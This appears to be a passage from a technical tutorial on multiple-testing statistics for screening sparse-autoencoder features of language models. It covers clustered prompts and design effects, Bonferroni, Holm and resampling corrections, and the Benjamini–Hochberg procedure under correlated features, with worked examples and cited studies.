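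The effect can be large in evaluations of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, standard errors that allow for clustering were 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones. The questions were therefore worth about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test with each question in ten languages, and 1.10 for another reading test. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 maintenance questions from 118 rules written by experts. Within a rule, the correlation was about 0.90 and the design effect about 40, which left an effective sample of roughly 130. Comparing the two best models question by question gave a p-value of 0.154, and comparing them rule by rule gave 0.507.

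Repeated answers to the same prompt are correlated, so they add less information than the same number of independent answers. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers (20 to each of 120 prompts) held as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same item ten times and found the ten judgements equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. However many times a researcher samples one prompt, the answers can't hold more information than $1/\rho$ independent observations, where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt.

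For a correlation, the clustering of both variables matters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that the relevant $\rho$ belongs to the product of the explanatory variable and the error. For a null feature this is roughly the feature's own within-cluster correlation, $\rho_x$, times the outcome's, $\rho_y$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (g-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}.$$

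With 500 prompts from 50 templates, ten from each, and with $\rho_y = 0.5$ and $\rho_x = 0.8$, the design effect is 4.6 and the effective sample size is 109. The textbook $z$ is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{4.6}$, or 2.1, so a null feature passes the Bonferroni p-value threshold of 3 in a million about 3% of the time. If all 16,384 features were null and clustered like this, about 480 would pass on average, instead of the 0.05 expected if the p-values were correct.

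Counting each token as a separate case is worse. All tokens in a prompt share one outcome, so $\rho_y$ is 1. With 50 tokens per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between a feature's activations on two tokens of the same text, the design effect is 15.7 and a null feature passes about 24% of the time. Pooling each feature's activations to one value per prompt avoids this.

The formula also implies that the effective sample size differs between features, because $\rho_x$ does. A simulation in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) used 40 clusters of ten. Clustering multiplied the variance by 7.94 for a variable that was constant within clusters, and by 0.23 for one that varied only within them. A feature that detects a template is like the constant variable, so its p-value will be far too small, while the p-value of a feature that varies freely within templates may be about right. Dividing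 $n$ by one average design effect would therefore leave template features overrepresented at the top of the list.

A permutation test can handle this if the shuffles preserve the clusters. With several answers per prompt, the researcher averages them first and shuffles the averages. With templates of equal size, the researcher moves each template's block of outcomes as a unit. The researcher can also shuffle only within templates, but this tests whether the feature is associated with failure among prompts of the same template. When the clusters are unknown, the researcher has to infer them. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does so by grouping prompts with similar embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning). If in doubt, clusters that are too broad are safer than clusters that are too narrow, provided that enough remain. MacKinnon and colleagues report that overly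 fine clusters generally lead to serious over-rejection, and that adding observations to the same clusters makes the problem worse.

A few clusters contain little evidence, which limits how small a p-value can get when whole clusters are moved. Eight clusters have 40,320 orders, so no p-value can fall below about 25 in a million. A standard error that allows for clustering is an alternative, but it is also unreliable with few clusters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, and false-positive rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters. At a threshold of 3 in a million, the false-positive rate is presumably inflated by a much larger factor.

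Moghadasi and Ghaderi built their 300 sentences from four templates and eight objects that one person gives to another, such as a drink, a book or the keys. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. Their top-ranked feature barely activates except on "the keys", and its p-value was below $10^{-10}$ even after correction. If each object is treated as one cluster, though, the feature picks out one object of eight, and the probability that this would be the object with the most failures by chance is 1 in 8.

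The appropriate p-value depends on the population the claim is about. The small p-value is reasonable for sentences with these eight objects, and the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% when the authors regenerated the sentences with five random seeds. For objects in general, they have a single case. Without the 45 "keys" sentences, only 5 features passed the correction instead of 146, although losing 42 failures also reduced the power of the second screen.

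## Bonferroni and resampling when features are dependent

The family-wise error rate (FWER) of a screen is the probability that it reports at least one null feature. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below a chosen level $\alpha$ by testing each of $m$ features at a threshold of $\alpha/m$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 16,384 features, a hit needs a p-value below $3.05 \times 10^{-6}$. This threshold corresponds to $|z| = 4.67$ or, with 500 prompts, a correlation of 0.207 in either direction.

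### Why Bonferroni holds under any dependence

The proof rests on the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose $m_0$ of the features are null and every p-value is valid. Then

$$P(\text{at least one null feature passes}) \;\le\; \sum_{j\ \text{null}} P\left(p_j \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\right) \;\le\; m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m} \;\le\; \alpha .$$

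The argument holds regardless of how the p-values are related or how many features are real. Take two null features, each tested at 0.025. If they never pass in the same screen, the FWER is exactly 5%. If they are independent, they occasionally pass together and the FWER is 4.94%. If one is a copy of the other, it is 2.5%. Dependence cannot push the FWER above 5%, but it can make the correction stricter than necessary, which reduces power.

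Šidák's formula replaces $\alpha/m$ with $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$, which gives an FWER of exactly $\alpha$ when all the features are null and the tests are independent. Under dependence the FWER can exceed $\alpha$. For two null features that never pass together, it is 5.06% rather than 5%. Šidák proved in 1967 that the formula keeps the FWER at or below $\alpha$ for two-sided tests on jointly normal statistics, whatever their correlations, and a feature screen comes close to meeting those conditions. But the formula raises the threshold only from 3.05 to 3.13 in a million, which lowers the correlation needed to pass by about 0.0002.

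Holm's method improves on Bonferroni without extra assumptions. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with $\alpha/m$, $\alpha/(m-1)$, $\alpha/(m-2)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. When the method reports its first null feature, only real features have been reported before it, so all $m_0$ null features are still in the list and the threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. An error therefore requires at least one null feature to have a p-value below $\alpha/m_0$, and by the union bound this happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

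There is no reason to use plain Bonferroni when Holm is available, but in a large screen the two rarely give different results. After 100 hits among 16,384 features, Holm's threshold is only 0.6% looser than Bonferroni's. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Holm rather than a false-discovery-rate method in their GPT-2 screen because they planned to compare each hit with its description by hand.

### Where the overlap comes from

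Two features with similar activations tend to pass or fail together because the screen compares both with the same outcomes. If a researcher shuffles the outcomes many times, the two features' correlations with the shuffled outcomes are themselves correlated, exactly as strongly as the features' columns in the matrix. The relevant correlation for a screen is therefore the one between pooled activations, with one value per prompt.

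Feature splitting is one source of such correlation. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter in the Gemma Scope SAEs. One SAE of 16,384 features had two for the letter L, one firing on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". Wider SAEs split concepts further. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues in which a single "San Francisco" feature in an SAE of 1 million features became two in one of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. The same paper found five features for coffee in a single SAE. An SAE with fewer features than there are underlying concepts can instead merge correlated concepts into one feature, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

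Absorption produces a less obvious kind of dependence. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fires instead, and also carries the information that the word starts with S. Training encourages this because the loss is lower with one active feature than with two. They reproduced the effect in artificial data where a general concept was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Features that matched these concepts exactly would have a correlation of 0.40. After absorption, the general feature fires only when the specific one doesn't, and the correlation is −0.11. Features for overlapping concepts can therefore be negatively correlated. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds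 of public ones.

Exact copies are probably rare. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that if two features always fired together with the same strength, the SAE could merge them into one and reconstruct the activations equally well with a smaller sparsity penalty. The penalty doesn't discourage two features from having nearly the same decoder direction while firing in different contexts. In their study of more than 600 SAEs, they counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. Redundancy was concentrated in the quarter of features with the largest share of total activation, which in the median SAE had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

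Features with similar decoder directions can fire on different tokens. Among pairs with closely aligned decoder directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% fired at largely separate positions in the text, and in 15.3% one feature's firing positions lay largely within the other's. In one SAE, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" had a decoder similarity of 0.74. They fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but on the same token only seven times. But a long prompt will usually contain both kinds of word, so the pooled activations of such features may still be correlated. Decoder similarity is therefore a poor substitute for computing the correlations from the screen's own matrix.

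Features for different concepts also fire together when the concepts share a subject. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) measured which features fire within the same block of 256 tokens. Features that fired together also tended to have similar directions, and those for mathematics and code grouped together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) examined 258 SAE features of a driving model over 106,360 road scenes. Linking every pair whose firing had a correlation above 0.20 put 238 of the 258 features in a single cluster. A chain of links can connect two unrelated features, but the result does suggest that weak correlations are widespread, at least in that model.

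### What the overlap costs

Suppose the 16,384 features consist of 2,048 groups of eight identical copies. Bonferroni still tests each feature at a threshold of 0.05/16,384, or about 3.05 in a million. But there are only 2,048 separate chances of a false hit, so the true FWER is about 2,048 times this threshold, or 0.6%. The average number of false hits is still 0.05, because each false hit occurs in all eight copies.

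A researcher who knew about the groups could divide 0.05 by 2,048 instead. This raises the p-value threshold eightfold but lowers the correlation needed for significance only from 0.207 to 0.187. The table shows the same calculation for other degrees of duplication, and the power to detect a true correlation of 0.20 at the ideal threshold.

| Distinct groups | True FWER under Bonferroni | Ideal p-value threshold | Correlation needed | Power |
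|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4.9% | 0.000003 | 0.207 | 44% |
| 2,048 | 0.6% | 0.000024 | 0.187 | 62% |
| 256 | 0.08% | 0.0002 | 0.166 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.05 | 0.088 | 99% |

In this range, halving the number of distinct features lowers the correlation needed by only about 0.007, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of that number. Bonferroni still loses noticeable power for features close to the threshold. When each distinct feature appears eight times, Bonferroni requires about 611 prompts to detect correlations as small as the ideal threshold can detect with 500. Collecting the extra 111 prompts may be easier than estimating the dependence.

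Real features overlap less neatly than this, and moderate overlap has little effect on a Bonferroni correction. Suppose two null features have normally distributed test results, and one passes the Bonferroni threshold by chance. The other also passes about 0.5% of the time if their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 10% of the time at 0.8, and about 43% at 0.95. The correction is therefore much stricter than necessary only when features are near-copies, and the weak correlations in the driving model would make almost no difference to a Bonferroni screen.

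### Counting an effective number of tests

Geneticists have the same problem, because neighbouring positions on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Some estimate an effective number of independent tests, $M_{\text{eff}}$, and divide 0.05 by that. The best-known formulas use the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ of the variables' correlation matrix. These eigenvalues always add up to $m$. They all equal 1 if the variables are uncorrelated, but if the variables are all copies of one variable, one eigenvalue is $m$ and the rest are 0.

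Dale Nyholt's formula, from 2004, uses the variance of the eigenvalues:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (m-1)\left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)}{m}\right).$$

This formula gives $m$ for unrelated variables and 1 for copies of a single variable, but it is badly wrong in between. For 2,048 groups of eight copies, 2,048 eigenvalues are 8 and the rest are 0, so the variance is 7 and the formula gives 16,377. That is almost the full count of 16,384, although only 2,048 of the variables are distinct.

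Li and Ji proposed a replacement in 2005. It counts one test for every eigenvalue of at least 1 and adds the fractional part of each eigenvalue:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \mathbf{1}[\lambda_i \ge 1] + \lambda_i - \lfloor \lambda_i \rfloor \Big).$$

For the eightfold copies this gives 2,048, which is correct. But if the copies within each group have a correlation of 0.999 instead of 1, the large eigenvalues drop from 8 to 7.993. Each then contributes 1.993 instead of 1, and the estimate rises to 4,096. Such a small change in correlation should not double the estimate.

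A more serious objection for feature screens is that the number of prompts limits Li and Ji's estimate of the effective number of tests. With 500 prompts, the sample correlation matrix has at most 499 eigenvalues above zero, however many features there are. The formula counts less than 2 for each, so the estimate can never exceed 998. For 16,384 independent features it would be roughly 750. Dividing 0.05 by 750 would produce a threshold of 67 in a million, and the true FWER would be about 66%. The features' columns all lie in a space of 499 dimensions, but they point in 16,384 different directions, and a random outcome can correlate by chance with any of them.

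A researcher could estimate the correlations from a much larger set of prompts, since this doesn't require outcomes. Even then, no single effective number of tests would suit every threshold. If two null features have results with a correlation of 0.8 and one passes at 0.05, the other also passes about 44% of the time, but only 10% of the time at the Bonferroni threshold. Because the results are nearly independent in the tails, an effective number estimated from overall correlation will often be too small for strict thresholds. It seems better to find the threshold directly by resampling.

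### Shuffling the outcomes and keeping the maximum

Westfall and Young's method, from 1993, uses permutation to find how large the best correlation in the whole screen would be by chance:

1. Compute the absolute correlation of every feature with the real outcomes.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the prompts, leave the feature matrix unchanged, and compute all $m$ absolute correlations again. Record only the largest.
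3. Repeat the second step $B$ times.
4. For each feature, count the shuffles, $b$, whose largest correlation is at least as large as that feature's real one. The adjusted p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, and the feature is a hit if this is at most 0.05.

Each shuffle tests every feature against the same shuffled outcomes, so it preserves any dependence among the features. If eight columns are identical, they have the same correlation with the outcomes in every shuffle, so the maximum of the eight equals the value for one. With 2,048 such groups, the threshold is about 0.187, and the researcher doesn't need to know that the groups exist.

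The threshold is the 95th percentile of the maximum's distribution, so 1,000 shuffles are enough for a reasonable estimate, while separate permutation tests need at least 327,680. The 1,000 shuffles take about 8 billion multiplications for the whole matrix. A step-down version gains a little more power by removing the significant features and recomputing the maxima over the rest, much as Holm's method does.

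*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used a test of this kind to compare SAE activations on two sets of prompts. The test statistic was the largest difference in mean activation over all features. This maximum averaged 1.43 across 200 shuffles and was 31.55 with the real labels. No shuffle reached the real value, so the adjusted p-value was just under 0.005, the smallest that 200 shuffles allow. The feature with this difference was 15th in the paper's ranking, which used standardised differences. The top-ranked feature had a raw difference of 11.87. Raw differences tend to be larger for features with large activations, so a weakly firing feature could separate the two sets perfectly and still not reach significance.

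Correlations remove the differences in scale, but rare features can still distort the maximum. Suppose again that one answer is far longer than the rest, with a standardised length of 8, and that 1,000 features each fire on a single prompt. If the features are spread at random, they cover about 430 of the 500 prompts. In 86% of shuffles, the longest answer lands on one of these prompts and produces a correlation of 0.36 or more. The threshold for every feature then rises to at least 0.36. The FWER is still correct, but the screen loses most of its power. The researcher can drop the rare features beforehand with a filter that ignores the outcomes, or use Westfall and Young's alternative version, which converts each correlation to that feature's own permutation p-value and records the smallest p-value in each shuffle. A feature that fires once cannot have a p-value below 0.002, so it no longer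 sets the threshold. However, calculating a p-value for each feature again requires a large number of shuffles.

The method is valid under two conditions. The prompts must be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which for templated prompts means shuffling whole templates, as with a single test. The method must also be accurate for the null features when other features are real. Shuffling breaks every association, so the shuffled maxima reflect the case where all features are null. Westfall and Young therefore assumed that the null features' results have the same joint distribution whether or not the other features are real, a condition they called subset pivotality. It holds if the null features are jointly independent of the outcome.

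Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of prompts, and answers are equally long on average whether or not it fires, but their standard deviation is twice as large when it does. The population correlation is zero, but the sample correlation varies about 1.7 times as much as it does across the shuffles, so the feature passes a threshold of $|z| = 4.67$ about 0.6% of the time instead of 0.0003%. Such a hit is a false discovery if the claim is about average length, even though the feature and length are dependent. This problem does not arise when the outcome is yes/no and the feature is recorded as firing or silent, because two yes/no variables with zero correlation are independent.

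### Simulating the noise without shuffling

Romano and Wolf developed step-down methods that need neither subset pivotality nor a full shuffle. Carlson combines their algorithm with a multiplier bootstrap, which simulates the sampling noise of each estimate. For a feature screen, it is convenient to regress each feature on the outcome. Let $b_j$ be the slope for feature $j$ and $u_{ij}$ the residual on prompt $i$, meaning the part of the activation that the regression leaves unexplained. Each prompt's contribution to the error in the slope is approximately

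$$\psi_{ij} = \frac{(y_i - \bar{y})\,u_{ij}}{s_y^2},$$

where $s_y^2$ is the variance of the outcome. If $s_j$ is the standard deviation of these contributions over the prompts, the test statistic is $t_j = \sqrt{n}\,b_j/s_j$. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Draw one random number $\xi_i$ per prompt from the standard normal distribution.
2. For every feature, compute $t_j^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,s_j}\sum_i \xi_i\,\psi_{ij}$, using the same $\xi_i$ for all features, and record the largest $|t_j^*|$.
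3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the threshold.
4. Report every feature whose $|t_j|$ exceeds the threshold. Remove those features, find the threshold for the rest, and continue until there are no new hits.

Each feature's contributions average zero even if its association with the behaviour is real, so the simulated statistics show only noise. Overlapping features have similar contributions from the same prompts, and because they share the same $\xi_i$, their $t_j^*$ are correlated. Each prompt keeps its own outcome and residual, so the method also allows for outcomes that vary more when a feature fires. With templated prompts, the researcher would draw one random number per template rather than one per prompt.

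A permutation test is exact at any sample size if its conditions hold, whereas the bootstrap is an approximation that improves as the sample grows. Carlson proves that the bootstrap works even when features greatly outnumber observations. Besides the conditions on tails and variances already described, the proof requires $\ln^5(mn)/n$ to tend to zero. With $m = 16{,}384$ features and $n = 500$ prompts, this quantity is about 2,000. The theorem is about the limit and sets no maximum for a particular sample, but a value so far from zero gives little reason to expect the approximation to be accurate.

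Carlson tested the procedure on 2,000 artificial datasets at each sample size, drawn from real SAE data, with a fake treatment assigned at random so that every hit was false. The procedure exceeded its nominal error rate only in the smallest samples, of 150 texts, and only when set to allow no false hits. Otherwise it was too strict. Carlson attributes the strictness to the bootstrap, which gives every feature normal tails even though the statistics of very rare features have lighter ones, making the threshold higher than necessary. When the simulation kept only features present in between 1% and 99% of the texts, the procedure became noticeably less strict in the larger samples.

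### Allowing a few false hits

A researcher who expects dozens of hits may accept a few false ones. The $k$-FWER is the probability of reporting $k$ or more null features, so controlling the 5-FWER at 5% means the screen reports at most four null features with probability at least 95%. The ordinary FWER is the case $k = 1$.

A simple version holds under any dependence. A threshold of $k\alpha/m$ produces at most $k\alpha$ false hits on average, so the probability of $k$ or more cannot exceed $\alpha$. In the running example, $k = 5$ lowers the correlation needed from 0.207 to 0.192. If the tests are independent, the number of false hits varies little enough that a correlation of 0.171 is sufficient, which is a bigger reduction than a perfect adjustment for eightfold copies would bring.

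To allow up to four false hits, resampling sets the threshold from the fifth-largest statistic in each repetition instead of the largest. The gain depends heavily on how much the features overlap. With 2,048 groups of eight identical copies, the eight largest statistics in each repetition are equal, so the fifth-largest is the same as the largest. Allowing four false hits then gains nothing, because a single false group produces eight.

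The step-down stage also becomes more complicated, because up to $k-1$ of the hits already found may be false, so the method cannot remove them all before finding the next threshold. Romano and Wolf's algorithm tries every way of putting $k-1$ of them back and uses the highest resulting threshold. With 100 hits and $k = 5$, there are about 3.9 million combinations to try. A shortcut is to put back only the $k-1$ weakest hits, which Carlson shows is valid if all the real effects are large enough.

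In theory $k$ has to be small, because the approximation worsens quickly as $k$ grows. Carlson suggests fixing a short list of values in advance, such as 1, 5 and 10, and reporting the smallest value at which each feature becomes a hit. Each value then has its own 5% guarantee, but the chance that at least one of the three fails could be as high as 15%, so together they do not carry a 5% guarantee.

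### Carlson's screens of survey answers

Carlson applied these methods to five existing datasets of written text, four from randomised experiments and one from a survey without a treatment. The fullest comparison comes from an experiment in which the economist Peter Andre and colleagues asked American households to explain in writing why inflation had risen in 2021 and 2022. The day before, one group had read an expert explanation that pent-up demand after the pandemic was the cause.

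Carlson passed each answer through a Gemma model with an SAE attached and recorded whether each feature fired anywhere in the text. Before testing, Carlson merged features with identical published descriptions, which removed some of the duplication. Setting aside 15% of the answers to check descriptions of the hits left 758 answers and 5,420 features that fired at least once. For each feature, a regression estimated how much the expert explanation changed the probability that the feature fired, using the same control variables as the original study.

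Bonferroni produced 97 hits and the resampling method 106. Allowing up to four false hits raised the number to 162. The results for this and a second experiment on inflation are as follows:

| Experiment | Answers | Features | Bonferroni | Resampling, FWER | Resampling, 5-FWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 97 | 106 | 162 |
| News article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 3 | 17 |

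Accounting for dependence thus added nine hits in the first experiment and none in the second. This fits the arithmetic for copied features, where even an eightfold overlap moves the threshold only modestly. Tolerating four false hits added 56 hits in the first experiment and 14 in the second. Most of the extra hits came from the weaker guarantee, and a researcher could have obtained some of them with the $k\alpha/m$ threshold, without resampling.

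The additional hits affected the conclusions. In the first experiment, Andre and colleagues coded the answers by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points. A feature for words such as "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by almost as much. The treatment also increased features for greed and for President Biden taking office, which the hand coding had missed. Carlson takes this to mean that the expert explanation strengthened beliefs some respondents already held. Some of the hits behind this interpretation appeared only under 5-FWER control.

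In the second experiment, the treatment group chose and read a news article about inflation, while the control group read about tourist attractions in Miami. The three hits under ordinary FWER control were of little interest; one was a feature for the word "a" or "an" before "result". The 17 hits under 5-FWER control included features for supply and demand, consumer spending and labour shortages. The guarantee allows up to four false hits, which would be nearly a quarter of the 17, and the method doesn't identify which hits are false. Four false hits would be only 2.5% of the 162 found in the first experiment. Methods that control the false discovery rate or false discovery exceedance limit the proportion of false hits instead of their number.

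Some hits also repeat the same finding, so Carlson grouped those with very similar descriptions and plotted only one from each group. In the two other experiments, moving from FWER to 5-FWER control raised the number of hits from 5 to 15 and from 46 to 128. The 46 hits came from only 138 emails, some written with ChatGPT's help and some without. That is fewer than the 150 texts at which the simulated FWER exceeded its limit, so these hits deserve more caution than those from the larger surveys.

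Carlson's placebo check can show whether a chosen $k$ is too large for the data. The researcher replaces the real treatment with a random one and runs the screen with increasing values of $k$ until it reports more hits than $k$ should allow. In an experiment on how people judge political dissent, with 879 answers and 4,697 features, $k$ could exceed 1,700 before this happened. The result is encouraging but applies only to that dataset. Since the guarantee concerns a probability of 5%, a researcher should also repeat the check with many random assignments.

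The texts in the five datasets are survey answers and work emails, which the SAE served only to describe, so none of the datasets concerns a model's behaviour. In the four experiments, the researchers assigned the treatments at random, so a placebo assignment can be generated in exactly the same way as the real one. In a screen for model failures, the failures are not randomly assigned, and a placebo has to keep related prompts together to imitate how failures cluster. The effects may also be smaller. A change of 37.8 percentage points is easy to detect with 758 answers, but a feature with a true correlation of 0.10 would pass the Bonferroni threshold in fewer than 1% of screens with 500 prompts.

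## False discovery rate methods when features are dependent

Four false hits matter much less among 162 hits than among 17, so limiting the share of false hits often suits a screen better than limiting their number. If a screen has $R$ hits and $V$ of them are null features, its false discovery proportion (FDP) is $V/R$, or zero if there are no hits. The researcher knows $R$ but not $V$. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the FDP over repetitions of the screen with new prompts, and a procedure controls the FDR at 10% if this average is at most 10%.

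When every feature is null, any hit makes the FDP 1, so the FDR equals the FWER. When some features are real, the FDR is usually lower, because one false hit among many real ones adds little to the FDP. Any method that controls the FWER therefore also controls the FDR, but a method that controls the FDR may not control the FWER.

Controlling the FDR suits a screen that supplies candidates for further work. If every hit will go through a quick second test, ten false hits in 100 waste some time, but the researcher also finds weaker features that Bonferroni would miss. Controlling the FWER is better when somebody will rely on individual hits, for example by using one feature to flag failures in a deployed model. It also helps when researchers report only some of their hits, because any selection from a screen with no false hits also has none. A 10% FDR doesn't protect selections in this way,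 since the ten most surprising hits out of 100 could be the ten false ones.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the standard method for controlling the FDR in 1995. For a target $q$ and $m$ features, the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{qk}{m}.$$

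It then reports the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. With ten features and a target of 10%, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.01:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Below threshold? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6–10 | 0.21 or more | 0.06–0.10 | no | no |

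The largest rank whose p-value meets its threshold is 4, so BH reports the first four features, including the third, whose p-value is above its own threshold. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would test every feature at 0.01 and report two.

In the 500-prompt example, if BH at 10% finds only one feature, that feature must have a p-value of at most 0.0000061, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.20. If it finds 100 features, the threshold rises to 0.0006 and a correlation of 0.153 is enough. If 40 mutually uncorrelated features had true correlations of 0.15, BH at 10% would find about 11 of them, along with about one null feature, while Bonferroni at 5% would find about four. Guo and colleagues applied BH to SAE features separately within each task.

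BH works because its threshold depends on the number of hits. With $R$ hits, the threshold is $\tau = qR/m$. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, rewrites the FDP as

$$\text{FDP} = q \cdot \frac{m_0}{m} \cdot L, \qquad L = \frac{\text{share of null features with } p \le \tau}{\tau},$$

where $m_0$ is the number of null features. This is an exact identity for any data. If the researcher had fixed $\tau$ in advance, $L$ would average 1 under any dependence, because each null feature has probability $\tau$ of passing. But BH chooses $\tau$ from the data. The FDR can differ from $q\,m_0/m$ only if the threshold tends to settle where the null features happen to be doing unusually well or unusually badly.

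### The dependence that BH allows

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the FDR is at most $q\,m_0/m$ when the tests are independent. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended the proof to a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the null features. Roughly, it requires that a larger p-value for any null feature never makes large p-values for the other features less likely. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a slightly weaker version, which is sufficient. Let $A$ be any set of p-value lists that a list cannot leave when some of its entries increase. Then for every null feature $j$, the probability

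$$P\big((p_1,\dots,p_m) \in A \,\big|\, p_j \le x\big)$$

must not fall as $x$ rises.

One-sided tests on jointly normal statistics satisfy PRDS if no correlation is negative. Feature screens normally use two-sided tests, which ignore the sign of the statistic, so even positive correlations do not guarantee PRDS. Switching to one-sided tests would not solve the problem, because absorption can make SAE features negatively correlated. A similar problem arises in genetics, where *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* considers PRDS likely to fail for a full set of correlated genetic variants.

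Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that holds under any dependence. It divides the target by

$$c(m) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m},$$

which is about 10.3 for 16,384 features. A 10% target thus becomes a BH procedure at 0.97%. With 100 hits, the correlation needed rises from 0.153 to 0.178. With fewer than six hits, the threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's at 5%, even though Bonferroni also holds under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee. The correction is therefore worth considering only for screens with many hits.

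### Two-sided tests on correlated features

For about twenty years, statisticians did not know whether ordinary BH controls the FDR for two-sided tests on correlated normal statistics. Simulations suggested that it did, and *On Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing* (2023) describes a strong belief among researchers that FDR control would hold for every correlation matrix.

*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample in which BH with a 1% target has an FDR above 1.04% whenever the number of tests is large enough. GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof. In the counterexample, 96% of the features are null and all the statistics share one random factor. When the factor is high, the null features' statistics move away from zero and the real features' statistics move towards it. Sun traced the excess to the 6% of cases in which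 the factor is more than 1.5 standard deviations above its mean. In those cases the real features no longer stand out, and false discoveries make up much of the remaining discoveries.

Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, shows that control fails at every target level. For common targets, the worst-case FDR is at least:

| Target | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
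|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 28.0% |

The one-sided figures require negative correlations between null and real features. All these figures are lower bounds, so worse examples may exist. Lei conjectures that the worst case grows no faster than these constructions as the target shrinks, but has proved this only for statistics that share a single factor.

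A feature screen could in principle resemble the counterexample. By chance, the failed prompts might include too many about code, which would raise the correlations of all the null code features and lower those of real features that rarely fire on code. Sun regards it as an empirical question whether real data have this pattern. An FDR of 12% instead of 10% would seldom change what a researcher does with a list of candidates, so the failure of the conjecture seems a weak reason to abandon BH, and it is a smaller problem than the variation between screens.

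### Right on average, wrong in one screen

Suppose all 16,384 features are copies of a single null feature, so they share one p-value. At a 10% target, BH compares the p-value at the last rank with $0.1 \times 16{,}384/16{,}384 = 0.1$, so it reports every feature if the shared p-value is at most 0.1 and none otherwise. On average, one screen in ten produces 16,384 false hits and the other nine produce none. The FDR is therefore exactly 10%, but whenever a screen produces hits, all of them are false.

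Milder overlap has a weaker effect of the same kind. Suppose 100 unrelated real features all pass, and the rest of the SAE consists of null features in about 2,000 groups of eight copies. The average FDP is still 10%, but 26% of screens have no false hits and 20% have at least 24, which is 19% or more of all hits. If the null features were independent, only about 0.2% of screens would have 24 or more false hits.

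Sun derived how the average and the spread depend on the correlations when these are weak and BH reports a substantial share of the features. The average FDP changes in proportion to the mean squared correlation, but its standard deviation grows with the square root of that quantity, which is much larger. A simulation with 10,000 tests, of which 1,000 were real, and a target of 10% gave:

| Typical correlation (root mean square) | Average FDP | Standard deviation |
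|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.1 points |
| 0.07 | 8.9% | 3.8 points |
| 0.10 | 9.0% | 5.2 points |
| 0.14 | 8.9% | 7.3 points |

The average is stable partly because the errors offset each other. When noise pushes many null features over the threshold, the extra hits cause BH to loosen it, and the excess of null features is proportionally smaller at a looser threshold.

Sun also built 1,000 datasets by adding artificial effects to real measurements of 10,000 genes in human liver samples, where the typical correlation was 0.28. BH at 10% had an average FDP of 8.0%, but the average was 27% in the fifth of datasets with the highest FDP and 1.5% in the fifth with the lowest. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) are among those who have warned geneticists about this kind of data, in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*.

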